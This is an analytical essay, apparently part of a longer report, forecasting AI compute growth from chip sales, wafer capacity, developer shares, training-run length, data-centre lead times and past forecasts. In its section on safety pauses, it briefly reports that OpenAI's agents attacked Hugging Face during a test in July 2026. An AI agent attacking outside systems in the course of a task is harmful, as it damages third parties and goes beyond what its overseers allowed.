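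Price-performance has no such limit, but not all of its growth can be repeated. You et al. estimate that a B200 costs around $6,000 to produce. If competition forced Nvidia to halve its $37,000 price, price-performance would double, which takes about two years at the recent rate. Nvidia could not keep halving the price, because the third halving would take it below the estimated production cost.

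### Wafers, AI's share and computing power per wafer

Fab output gives another way to calculate the same growth. AI compute equals the number of advanced logic wafers, times AI's share of them, times the computing power per AI wafer. AI compute sold per year grew 2.5x from 2024 to 2025, from 5.3 million H100e to about 13 million.

TSMC's accounts allow a rough estimate of growth in the number of wafers. Its N5 and N3 nodes supplied 52% of wafer revenue in 2024 and 60% in 2025, while the company's total sales grew 1.35x, so revenue from the two nodes grew about 1.56x. Some of that came from higher prices, so the number of wafers probably grew by around 1.45x. AI's share of these wafers rose from about 7% to 10%, by the Epoch AI estimates described earlier. Dividing the total growth in AI computing power by the growth in wafers and in AI's share leaves 1.2x for computing power per wafer.

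| Factor | Growth, 2024–2025 | How long it can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers made | about 1.45x | As long as companies keep adding fabs and EUV machines |
| AI's share of those wafers | about 1.4x | Until AI uses nearly all of them |
| Computing power per wafer | about 1.2x | Indefinitely, but unevenly |
| AI compute | 2.5x | |

These estimates are rough. Part of the 1.45x growth in output came from fuller use of existing lines, which also cannot be repeated. If AI's share did not rise, as Epoch AI's alternative figure implies, computing power per wafer must have grown 1.7x to make up the difference.

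That is unlikely, because most AI chips sold in both years came from the N5 family of nodes, and a Blackwell chip has only about 1.2 times as much computing power per square millimetre as an H100. The H100 had 3.2 times as much as the A100, because Nvidia also changed to a newer node. Computing power per square millimetre grew by an average of 1.36x a year from the A100 in 2020 to Blackwell in late 2024, but nearly all of that growth came with the H100.

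Spending and wafer output need not grow at the same rate. If buyers want more chips than fabs can supply, prices rise and spending grows without adding computing power. A forecaster who follows only spending would then overestimate AI compute. The shortage also puts pressure on fabs to expand, which a forecaster who follows only wafers would miss.

### The ceiling on AI's share

AI can take a larger share of advanced logic for only so long. Suppose AI's wafer use grows by a factor *g* each year and total capacity by a factor *c*. AI's share then grows by *g*/*c*, and the time it takes to rise from *s* to a ceiling *S* is

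*t* = ln(*S*/*s*) / ln(*g*/*c*)

If AI starts with 12% of wafer capacity, and its wafer use grows 1.65x a year while total capacity grows 1.25x, its share grows 1.32x a year. That share reaches 100% after ln(1/0.12)/ln(1.32), or about 7.6 years. If AI's wafer use doubles each year instead, its share reaches 100% in about 4.5 years.

AI's share would probably stop rising before it reached 100%, because phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need advanced processors, and some of their makers would pay a great deal to keep their supply. The table therefore also includes a ceiling of 60%. Its last row uses the faster wafer growth estimated for 2025.

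| AI's wafer use | Total capacity | Years to reach 60% | Years to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65x a year | 1.25x a year | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| 2x a year | 1.25x a year | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 2x a year | 1.45x a year | 5.0 | 6.6 |

Once AI's share of wafers stops rising, its wafer use can grow only as fast as capacity. If computing power per wafer improves 1.35x a year, growth in sales of AI computing power falls from about 2.2x a year (1.65 × 1.35) to about 1.7x (1.25 × 1.35). A forecaster who kept extrapolating the old rate would overestimate yearly sales fourfold after five years.

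In this simple model, growth holds steady until AI's share of chip output reaches its ceiling and then drops at once, so the drop could not be predicted from the earlier growth data alone. In practice, growth would slow more gradually, as AI companies had to outbid increasingly determined customers for each additional wafer.

AI would reach the limit sooner on a single node than across all advanced logic. SemiAnalysis projects that AI's share of N3 will rise to 86% in 2027, and at that pace it would reach 100% within another five months. N3 supplied only about 38% of advanced wafers in late 2025, so if AI took 86% of N3 and nothing from other nodes, its share of all advanced logic would be just 33%. Capacity on other nodes would be of little immediate help, because engineers would first have to redesign their N3 chips to use it.

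A shortage on one node can also end sooner. When AI chip designers move from N3 to N2, they start with a small share of N2 wafers, and that share can rise again. But they will have to compete with phone makers for the first of those wafers. Moving to a new node postpones the ceiling on advanced logic as a whole only if the node adds to total capacity.

### Nesov's slowdown and Dean's reply

Both decompositions appear in a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI forecasters publish. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) starts with the largest groups of connected chips used to train AI models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips. It was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, with about 160 times the raw speed of the GPT-4 system, which is growth of 3.55x a year.

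Nesov attributes most of this to money. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion in 2024, including buildings and networking, and he estimated $22–28 billion for Abilene. Cost therefore grew about 2.35x a year, while price-performance improved about 1.4x. (The product is 3.3x because these figures cover only 2024 to 2026, when speed grew a little more slowly.)

If costs kept rising at that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the 2028 figure borderline plausible but thought nobody would pay the 2030 figure unless AI had become far more capable and a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance improves, which is 1.4x a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about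 2050.

Romeo Dean, who had published his own forecast of AI compute that spring, replied with a calculation based on supply. He estimated growth over the next three years by multiplying the annual growth in performance per unit of chip area (1.35x), AI chip production (1.65x) and the share of chips used in one training run (1.5x). The result, about 3.4x a year, was close to Nesov's rate. But Dean expected some growth in supply to continue after the one-time gains ended. His best guesses were 1.3x a year for production and 1.2x for performance per area, or 1.56x together. Over 22 years, growth at that rate would multiply compute by about 11 times as much as growth at 1.4x.

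Dean suggested that Nesov's figure was too low partly because it assumed constant profit margins, which should fall if investment slowed. Nesov answered that margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system, so removing them entirely would be a one-time saving of 2.8 years out of 22.5. He also doubted that total wafer supply would matter to a single company limited by its budget.

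He did concede the point about budgets. The largest projects of the internet boom around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and by 2025 the largest technology companies were each investing about $80 billion a year. If the largest AI budgets grow by a similar multiple after 2028, spending will grow about 1.1x a year and total growth will be roughly 1.55x a year. The two forecasters agreed that the next 2,000-fold increase could plausibly then arrive around 2045.

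The agreement between Dean's and Nesov's forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the long-run factors are judgements and Nesov adjusted one of his after hearing Dean's argument. Nesov also expected a crash in the early 2030s followed by a recovery, so 1.55x would describe the average and not any particular year. Both forecasts assume that AI does not transform the economy first.

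Another participant pointed out that better chips depend on growing research budgets, which chip sales pay for. If spending on AI chips stopped growing, price-performance might improve more slowly as well. Nesov accepted that this would make the slowdown worse. Bloom and colleagues' work supports the objection, since they found that chip makers sustained past progress only by employing many more researchers.

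### Could high prices speed up fab construction?

The ceiling calculation assumes that capacity grows 1.25x a year however scarce wafers become. This is its most doubtful assumption, because AI companies could afford to pay far more for wafers. At $20,000 a wafer and the yields used earlier, the logic in a B300 costs about $1,000, while the chip sells for about $43,000. Tripling the wafer price would add about $2,000 to the cost of the chip, which is less than 5% of its selling price.

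Such prices would give a foundry a strong reason to build. In the hypothetical fab described earlier, tripling the wafer price to $60,000 would lower the chance of using the next unit of capacity needed to justify building it from 50% to 14%. If foundries responded by expanding capacity 1.5x a year, AI compute would still grow about 2.0x a year after AI's share reached its ceiling, compared with 1.7x in the original example.

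The cost would be enormous but not obviously out of reach. Fabs made about 4 million advanced logic wafers in 2025. At the price of TSMC's first Arizona fab, $600 million for each thousand wafers of monthly capacity, five years of growth would cost roughly:

| Growth in capacity | Yearly output after five years | Average investment per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x a year | 12 million wafers | $80 billion |
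| 1.5x a year | 30 million wafers | $260 billion |

Even growth of 1.25x would cost more than TSMC's capital budget for 2026, unless the company can upgrade old lines cheaply. But buyers were spending $205 billion a year on AI chips in late 2025, and they could finance much of the expansion themselves, as some have offered to do for memory at SK Hynix.

EUV machines would be harder to obtain than money. Producing 30 million wafers a year would take about 1,000 of them for logic alone, assuming about 20 EUV exposures per wafer and the machine speed that Dylan Patel used. Patel expects about 700 to exist in 2030, and memory makers need some of those. Faster machines could close the gap, but higher wafer prices would not lead to more machines until ASML and its suppliers had also expanded.

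Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between the decision to expand and the result. Buying chips takes around half a year, upgrading a fab takes about two years, and building a new one takes four to five. Investors prefer to see the return on one expansion before they pay for the next, so longer projects also delay later expansions. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as current trends imply.

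Epoch AI concedes that heavy spending could shorten these delays and that there is little evidence of how much time it would save. Its main example is the Colossus data centre, which xAI completed in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. But xAI put Colossus in an existing factory building, and a data centre does not need years of yield improvement, so the example is weak evidence about fabs.

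The memory boom is a more direct test of the short-term effect of high prices on output. The jump in DRAM prices brought little extra output within twelve months. High prices may have a larger effect from 2028, when fabs that chip makers began building during the boom start production.

A company will build a new fab only if it expects prices to still be high when the fab opens, which a shortage today doesn't guarantee. Long contracts and advance payments can move this risk to the buyer. AI companies could also pay a foundry to keep finished cleanrooms empty until demand is certain. That would cost far less than paying for fully equipped fabs and would cut the delay by one to two years.

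## From the world's AI chips to a single training run

Faster fab construction would give the world more AI chips, but the defender's fourth premise is about a much narrower quantity, the computation that one developer uses to train one model. For the largest language models, that quantity has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. This is twice the recent growth rate of AI compute sold. Developers can increase training compute faster than the chip supply grows for a while by using a larger share of the chips and training for longer.

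### Training compute as a product

The size of a training run is the product of six quantities:

training compute = *N* × *s* × *p* × *F* × *u* × *T*

*N* is the number of AI chips operating in the world, in H100e, *s* is the developer's share of them, and *p* is the fraction of that share used for the run. *F* is the peak speed of one H100e, and *u*, utilisation, is the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation is below 1 because chips lose time waiting for data and recovering from failures. *T* is the length of the run in seconds.

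| Factor | Value at the end of 2025 | Recent growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips operating, *N* | 12–16 million H100e | about 3 |
| OpenAI's share, *s* | 11–15% | 1.1–1.5 |
| Part of its chips in one run, *p* | about 12% | unknown |
| Utilisation, *u* | 15–35% | unknown |
| Length, *T* | about five months | 1.4 |

Developers do not publish *p*, but it can be roughly estimated from how they use their compute. OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs in 2024, and in 2025 it divided its chips about evenly between research and serving customers. If final runs still took a tenth of research compute in 2025, they used about 5% of the fleet's total chip time that year. A single five-month run that used all of that time would have needed about 12% of the chips.

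The utilisation range comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). Denain and Wu assume it for ordinary training on a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, they assume much lower values, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. During reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently.

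At the end of 2025, OpenAI might then use 11% of 16 million H100e, or 1.76 million, and put 12% of those, about 211,000, on a single run. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so together they could reach 2.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation they would achieve 6.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. Over 150 days, or 13 million seconds, the run would take about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

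The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. The example's result is higher partly because it assumes one model used all the compute that OpenAI might have devoted to final runs in a year. The result would be 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 15% utilisation and 9.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 35%.

### How fast training runs have grown

An earlier study by Epoch AI, with data up to May 2024, found that growth in training compute had slowed twice. Among the ten largest models of any kind, it slowed around 2018 to 4.2x a year, with a 90% range of 3.6x to 4.9x. Among the largest language models, it slowed to about 5x a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models in other fields. One plausible reason for the earlier slowdown is that researchers had begun with experiments far smaller than their computers allowed. Once their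 experiments reached that limit, they needed large dedicated clusters to go further.

The rate for recent years is less certain because developers now disclose little. Training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Grok 4, released 28 months later, took 25 times as much, which is growth of 4.0x a year. Epoch AI says it has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the 5x figure is almost no evidence about growth in 2026.

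### Who uses the chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold were operating at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of those operating. The five largest developers together probably used less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, models for images and biology, and smaller developers' language models, among other things.

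Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated these estimates in September. The estimates cover the chips a developer uses, whether it owns or rents them.

| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
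| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the operating total if that total was 16 million, but 51% if it was only 12 million. The May conclusion that the five used less than half therefore holds by a clear margin only if buyers install chips within about three months of buying them.

OpenAI's figure has the firmest basis because the company disclosed its data centres' power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power into chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s. One gigawatt can therefore run about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 1.2 million H100s.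 OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025, but its computing power grew about 4.5x because most of the chips it added were the newer type.

A second method, based on OpenAI's cloud bills, gives nearly the same total for the end of 2025, 1.64 million H100e, but a higher one for the end of 2024, 506,000 instead of 384,000. On those figures, OpenAI's computing power grew 3.2x in 2025, hardly faster than the world stock, which tripled. OpenAI's share may therefore be rising quickly or barely rising, depending on which 2024 estimate is right. The evidence for a rising share is clearer for Anthropic, whose computing power grew from about 209,000 H100e to 1.19 million in a year, although the earlier figure also comes from cloud bills.

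### When a developer's share can rise no further

A developer that grows faster than the world stock will eventually run out of other people's chips. Epoch AI works through an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of operating compute and quadruple their chips each year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so after *t* years it is

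20% × (4/3)<sup>*t*</sup>

Growing by a third each year, the share doubles after ln 2 / ln (4/3), or about 2.4 years, and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the joint share of all five large developers grew that fast from 38%, they would be using every AI chip in the world after 3.4 years.

They would meet resistance well before then. Cloud companies have committed much of their capacity in long contracts, and advertising businesses earn a great deal from recommendation systems. Some deals only move chips from one frontier developer to another. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. The deal raised Anthropic's share of the world's compute and lowered SpaceXAI's, but left the five developers' combined share unchanged.

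Once the share stops rising, a developer's computing power can grow only as fast as the world's. The table shows how this would affect training runs if *p* and utilisation stayed constant.

| Situation | Chips operating | Developer's share | Length of run | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth | 3x | 1.33x | 1.4x | 5.6x a year |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3x | 1.33x | 1x | 4x a year |
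| Share also stops rising | 3x | 1x | 1x | 3x a year |
| World stock slows to the growth rate of sales | 2.5x | 1x | 1x | 2.5x a year |

After five years, growth of 5x a year produces 32 times as much as growth of 2.5x a year. A forecast that extends the training trend without accounting for chip supply could be too high by that factor.

The world could in principle speed up chip production to make up the difference. Epoch AI expected total spending on AI data centres and chips to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. If spending were still $1 trillion in 2027 and price-performance improved by 1.49x a year, the latest estimate, spending would have to grow 2.7x a year for computing power to grow 4x a year. It would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*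 reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was already on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

### Most research compute never reaches a final run

A developer with a fixed number of chips can still train a larger model by taking chips away from other work. Denain and Wu found that final runs, the ones that produce released models, made up less than a quarter of spending on research compute at three companies: 9.6% at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

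These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

If OpenAI used half of its chips for a single run, *p* would rise from 12% to 50% and the run would be about four times as large. This increase is less than a year of growth at 5x per year, and the company could make it only once. It would also have to stop most of its experiments or turn away paying customers.

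Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found better methods for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. In a rough illustration with $2 million spent on post-training in each case, a model trained with the new methods and $20 million of earlier training could match one trained with the old methods and $200 million of earlier training. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and too many experiments while rivals were releasing better coding models.

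Epoch AI expected post-training to grow until it took up most of the budget, after which total training compute would have to rise again. That is reasonable, but GPT-5 still counts against the fourth premise, which assumes that competition pushes developers to make each run as large as their chips allow. In this case, it pushed OpenAI towards a smaller run.

Safety concerns can have the same effect. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. A forecast based on chip supply would not have predicted these pauses, because the chips existed and OpenAI chose not to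 train on them.

### Why longer runs stop paying

The time developers spend training their largest language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 models with known training times. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for about a fifth of a 5x annual increase in training compute.

Longer runs have a cost besides the chips. A developer that waits before starting can use better chips and better training methods, so a very long run ends up worse than a shorter one that started later and finished on the same day. Suppose the amount of useful training per dollar grows at a continuous rate *g*. For a run of length *T* that ends on a fixed date, the useful training is proportional to

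*T* × *e*<sup>−*gT*</sup>

The first factor rises with the length of the run, and the second falls because a longer run has to start earlier, with older technology. Their product is largest when *T* = 1/*g*.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3x a year and hardware price-performance 1.35x. That makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length for a training run 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in both rates, the range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep lengthening at 1.4x a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though it could be between August 2025 and September 2029.

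The limit is less strict than the formula suggests. A 12-month run would deliver about 94% as much useful training as an 8.6-month run, so a developer with another reason to run longer would lose little. Developers may also be able to add new chips or change methods partway through a run. But the formula does not justify runs of two or three years, so growth from longer runs probably ends before 2030.

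### From a sale to a working chip

Chip makers record a sale when they deliver the hardware, often to a company that builds it into servers. The data centre then has to install, connect and cool the servers. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Overheating racks also held up many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025, after cloud companies had received them.

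The faster the stock of chips sold grows, the larger the share that a given delay leaves waiting for installation. If the stock triples in a year, a one-quarter delay leaves 24% of it uninstalled, and a two-quarter delay leaves 42%. If growth slowed to 1.4x a year, a two-quarter delay would leave only 15%. A constant delay does not change the growth rate of operating chips. But if the delay lengthened from one quarter to two over a year, operating chips would grow 2.3x that year while chips sold grew 3x.

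Using an average delay can also mislead. Epoch AI gives the extreme case in which two thirds of chips start operating after a year and the rest almost at once. With the stock tripling each year, 56% of all chips sold would be operating. A forecaster who applied a one-year delay to every chip would estimate 33%.

Chips also need electricity. The roughly 13 million H100e sold in 2025 would draw about 11 gigawatts if all were as efficient as the GB200, or 13 to 15 gigawatts including cooling and other losses. Efficiency gains slow the growth in power demand. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for electrical power every ten, according to Epoch AI, so computing power per watt has grown about 1.4x a year. If sales grew 2.5x a year, each year's chips would still need about 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's.

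Electricity supply does not seem to have limited the world's total AI computing power so far, even though large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. If buyers could not power their chips, they would eventually stop ordering more, but sales have kept growing. Sales could continue to grow for a few quarters after a shortage began, however, because buyers may stockpile chips to secure their place in the queue.

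Constructing the data centre takes longest. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, counting from the first land clearing visible in satellite images. It usually allows 150 days between a finished roof and the first working chips. Buying chips takes only about half a year, so a company has to start building well before it orders them. Forecasters can therefore see the largest sites a year or more before they open.

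### Do longer lead times slow growth?

Epoch AI's argument that lead times grow with scale rests on the following thresholds, which Epoch AI gives for one developer's compute.

| Investment | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
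| $300 billion | A new fab | 4–5 years |

Longer projects slow growth only if investors wait for the result of one before they pay for the next. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. Five more steps of 2.2x would bring it to about $770 billion, by 2030 if each took a year. If investors do wait, and every tenfold increase adds a year to the lead time, each step takes about four months longer than the one before, and the five steps take ten years instead of five. Epoch AI forecast the same five-year delay for a trillion-dollar cluster.

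The records of 2026 support the claim that larger projects take longer. xAI built Colossus 1, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days, though xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says others had estimated 24 months. Colossus 2 had no working chips in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's timeline, and passed one million H100e some 16 months later, around July 2026. Eleven times the computing power took about a year longer, which almost exactly matches the argument's prediction. But these are only two sites, both built by the same company, so the match could easily be luck.

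Other sites have been faster than the argument assumed. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* now projects that it will be complete in 2028, at 1.6 gigawatts. The developer of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026. By November the site's computing equipment could draw 824 megawatts, or roughly 1.15 gigawatts with cooling and other losses, so the project was close to schedule.

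Growth had not slowed by late 2026 either. From August 2024 to May 2026, the record for computing power at one site grew 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI, although errors in the data could put the true rate between 2.3x and 5.1x. At 3.3x a year, the record would have reached about 1.3 million H100e by early November 2026, and Colossus 2 had 1.5 million. OpenAI's compute spending was growing faster than before, rising from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, with $50 billion planned for 2026.

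The weak step in the argument is the assumption that investors wait for one round of sites to earn a return before funding the next. Developers and cloud companies began their next sites before the last ones had even opened. They could do that because revenue was rising quickly, with Anthropic's annualised sales more than tripling in the first quarter of 2026. If revenue growth slowed, investors might well start to wait, and the longer lead times would then matter.

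The building schedule suggests slower growth at single sites. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. That is growth of about 2.2x a year from November 2026, and it would leave the largest site about 30% below the earlier trend line. Delays are also more likely than early completions. But a developer can spread its chips over many sites, so its total may keep growing faster than the largest site.

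### What the largest sites could train

A training run is easiest to manage at one site, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. If a developer used all of Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100e for 8.6 months at 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would use about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, 20 times as much as Grok 4. At 5x growth a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, training runs would reach that size around May 2027. To stay on that trend, a developer would have to devote almost all of Colossus 2, the world's largest site, to one model from late 2026, but SpaceX rents part of it to others.

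The gap widens after that. A run of the same length on all of Hyperion, starting in January 2028, would finish that September with about 2.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. The trend reaches about 8.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> by then, which would take three to four Hyperions. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could increase the run's total by a factor of up to two. To make up the rest, a developer would have to join several campuses into one system, which companies have so far demonstrated only on smaller runs.

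## Past forecasts of computing power compared with what happened

Forecasters have extrapolated the growth of computing power since at least the 1980s, and many of their target dates have passed. Early forecasts predicted price, measured as how many operations per second $1,000 buys. Later ones also predicted the total supply of AI chips, which depends on spending as well as price. Since 2023, higher spending has added more to that supply than falling prices have, so even a perfect price forecast would have missed most of its growth.

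### Moravec and Kurzweil on the price of computation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that the computation a dollar buys had grown about a thousandfold every 20 years, or 1.41x a year. He estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. By extending the trend, he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

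Both arrived earlier than forecast. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $5.2 million, and it ran slightly faster than 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. In 2020 Microsoft released a games console, the Xbox Series X, that also exceeded 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s and cost $499. The table gives launch prices, and those for the two graphics cards don't include the rest of the computer.

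| Hardware | Year | Price | Operations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech System X | 2003 | $5.2 million | 2.0 × 10<sup>9</sup> (64-bit) |
| Radeon HD 4870 graphics card | 2008 | $299 | 4.0 × 10<sup>12</sup> (32-bit) |
| Xbox Series X | 2020 | $499 | 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> (32-bit) |
| GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card | 2025 | $1,999 | 5.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> (32-bit) |
| The same card in 8-bit arithmetic | 2025 | $1,999 | 4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

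Most of the gain came between 2003 and 2008, when ordinary buyers could first use graphics processors for general arithmetic. The comparison makes the graphics card look better than it is, because a supercomputer's price includes its network and its speed figure is for more precise arithmetic. Moravec also had general instructions in mind, whereas a graphics processor reaches its peak speed only on highly parallel work.

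After that jump, 32-bit computation per dollar grew only 1.17x a year. Applying Moravec's rate to the 2008 card would have predicted about 24 times as much computation per dollar in 2025 as the RTX 5090 delivered. Moravec's dates held up because a change of processor type raised computation per dollar far above his trend line, and it is still above the line despite the slower growth since.

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. The RTX 5090, a $2,000 graphics card, exceeds that figure, so the forecast is correct if that price counts as cheap.

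The inventor Ray Kurzweil was much more optimistic. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009 and 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, his estimate for the human brain, in 2019. Graphics cards met the 2009 target a year early. But in 2019 a good card delivered about 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> 32-bit operations per second for each $1,000, less than a thousandth of his prediction. Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) moved the 2019 target to 2023. That date has also passed, and even in 8-bit arithmetic the RTX 5090 falls short of the target by a factor of 48.

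Kurzweil overestimated the growth rate. He believed that it was rising, because the doubling time for computation per dollar had fallen from about three years early in the twentieth century to about one year at its end. His forecasts for 2009 and 2019 imply that computation per dollar would grow 2.7x a year. From 2008 to 2025 it actually grew 1.32x a year, even counting the switch from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic as progress. If that rate continues, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> 8-bit operations per second around 2039, twenty years later than he forecast.

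He made the forecast a few years before Dennard scaling ended, when clock speeds were still rising quickly. He had a long historical record and interpreted it reasonably, but the trend later changed.

This failure concerns only price. Companies had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, which together can perform about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> 8-bit operations per second, two million times Kurzweil's figure for one brain. Buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

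### Cotra's training budget

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, projected both the price of computation and spending on it in her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She wanted to estimate when developers could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2020, after allowing for utilisation, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the budget would double every two years after that.

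Cotra's five-year forecast implied that in 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so her projected budget of $1 billion would buy 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The largest known training run of that year, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The forecast was close partly because two errors offset each other. Epoch AI estimated that the Grok 4 run cost about $490 million, half of Cotra's budget, which means that each dollar bought about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, 2.5 times as much as she expected.

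The size of the price error depends on utilisation. An H100 rented for $2 an hour and running at 30% of its peak speed provides 5.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar, only a third more than Cotra assumed.

Cotra's assumptions for later years already look too low. She assumed that budgets would double every two years and prices would halve every 2.5 years. Training compute would then grow 1.87x a year, and a run in 2027 would use about 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. At the recent growth rate of 5x a year, training runs would pass that level in early 2026. Her model had no separate estimate of how many chips the world could make, so it cannot be used to test forecasts based on chip output.

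### Dean's forecast of the stock of AI compute

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, April 2025) starts from chip production. Dean wrote it to support AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, and later defended its assumptions against Nesov. It calculates H100e by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of its numbers, which for most chips gives the same ratio as Epoch AI's 8-bit measure.

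He expected the average chip to deliver 1.35x more computing power per unit of area each year and factories to make 1.65x more AI chip area. Multiplying these gives 2.23x, which he rounded to 2.25x. He based the chip area forecast on packaging and HBM, which he thought would limit production. Suppliers planned to expand both by about 1.6x a year, but they had expanded them by about 2.5x in 2024, so he expected them to beat their plans and double output each year. He then divided this 2x by 1.2, because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, to get roughly 1.65x.

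| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per unit of chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| AI chip area made, in H100-sized chips | 3 million | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| AI compute made, in H100e | 2 million | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Stock at end of year, in H100e | 4 million | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

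The figures for 2023 and 2024 were retrospective estimates. For 2027, the forecaster added a little to the trend in chip efficiency because he expected AI systems to help design specialised chips.

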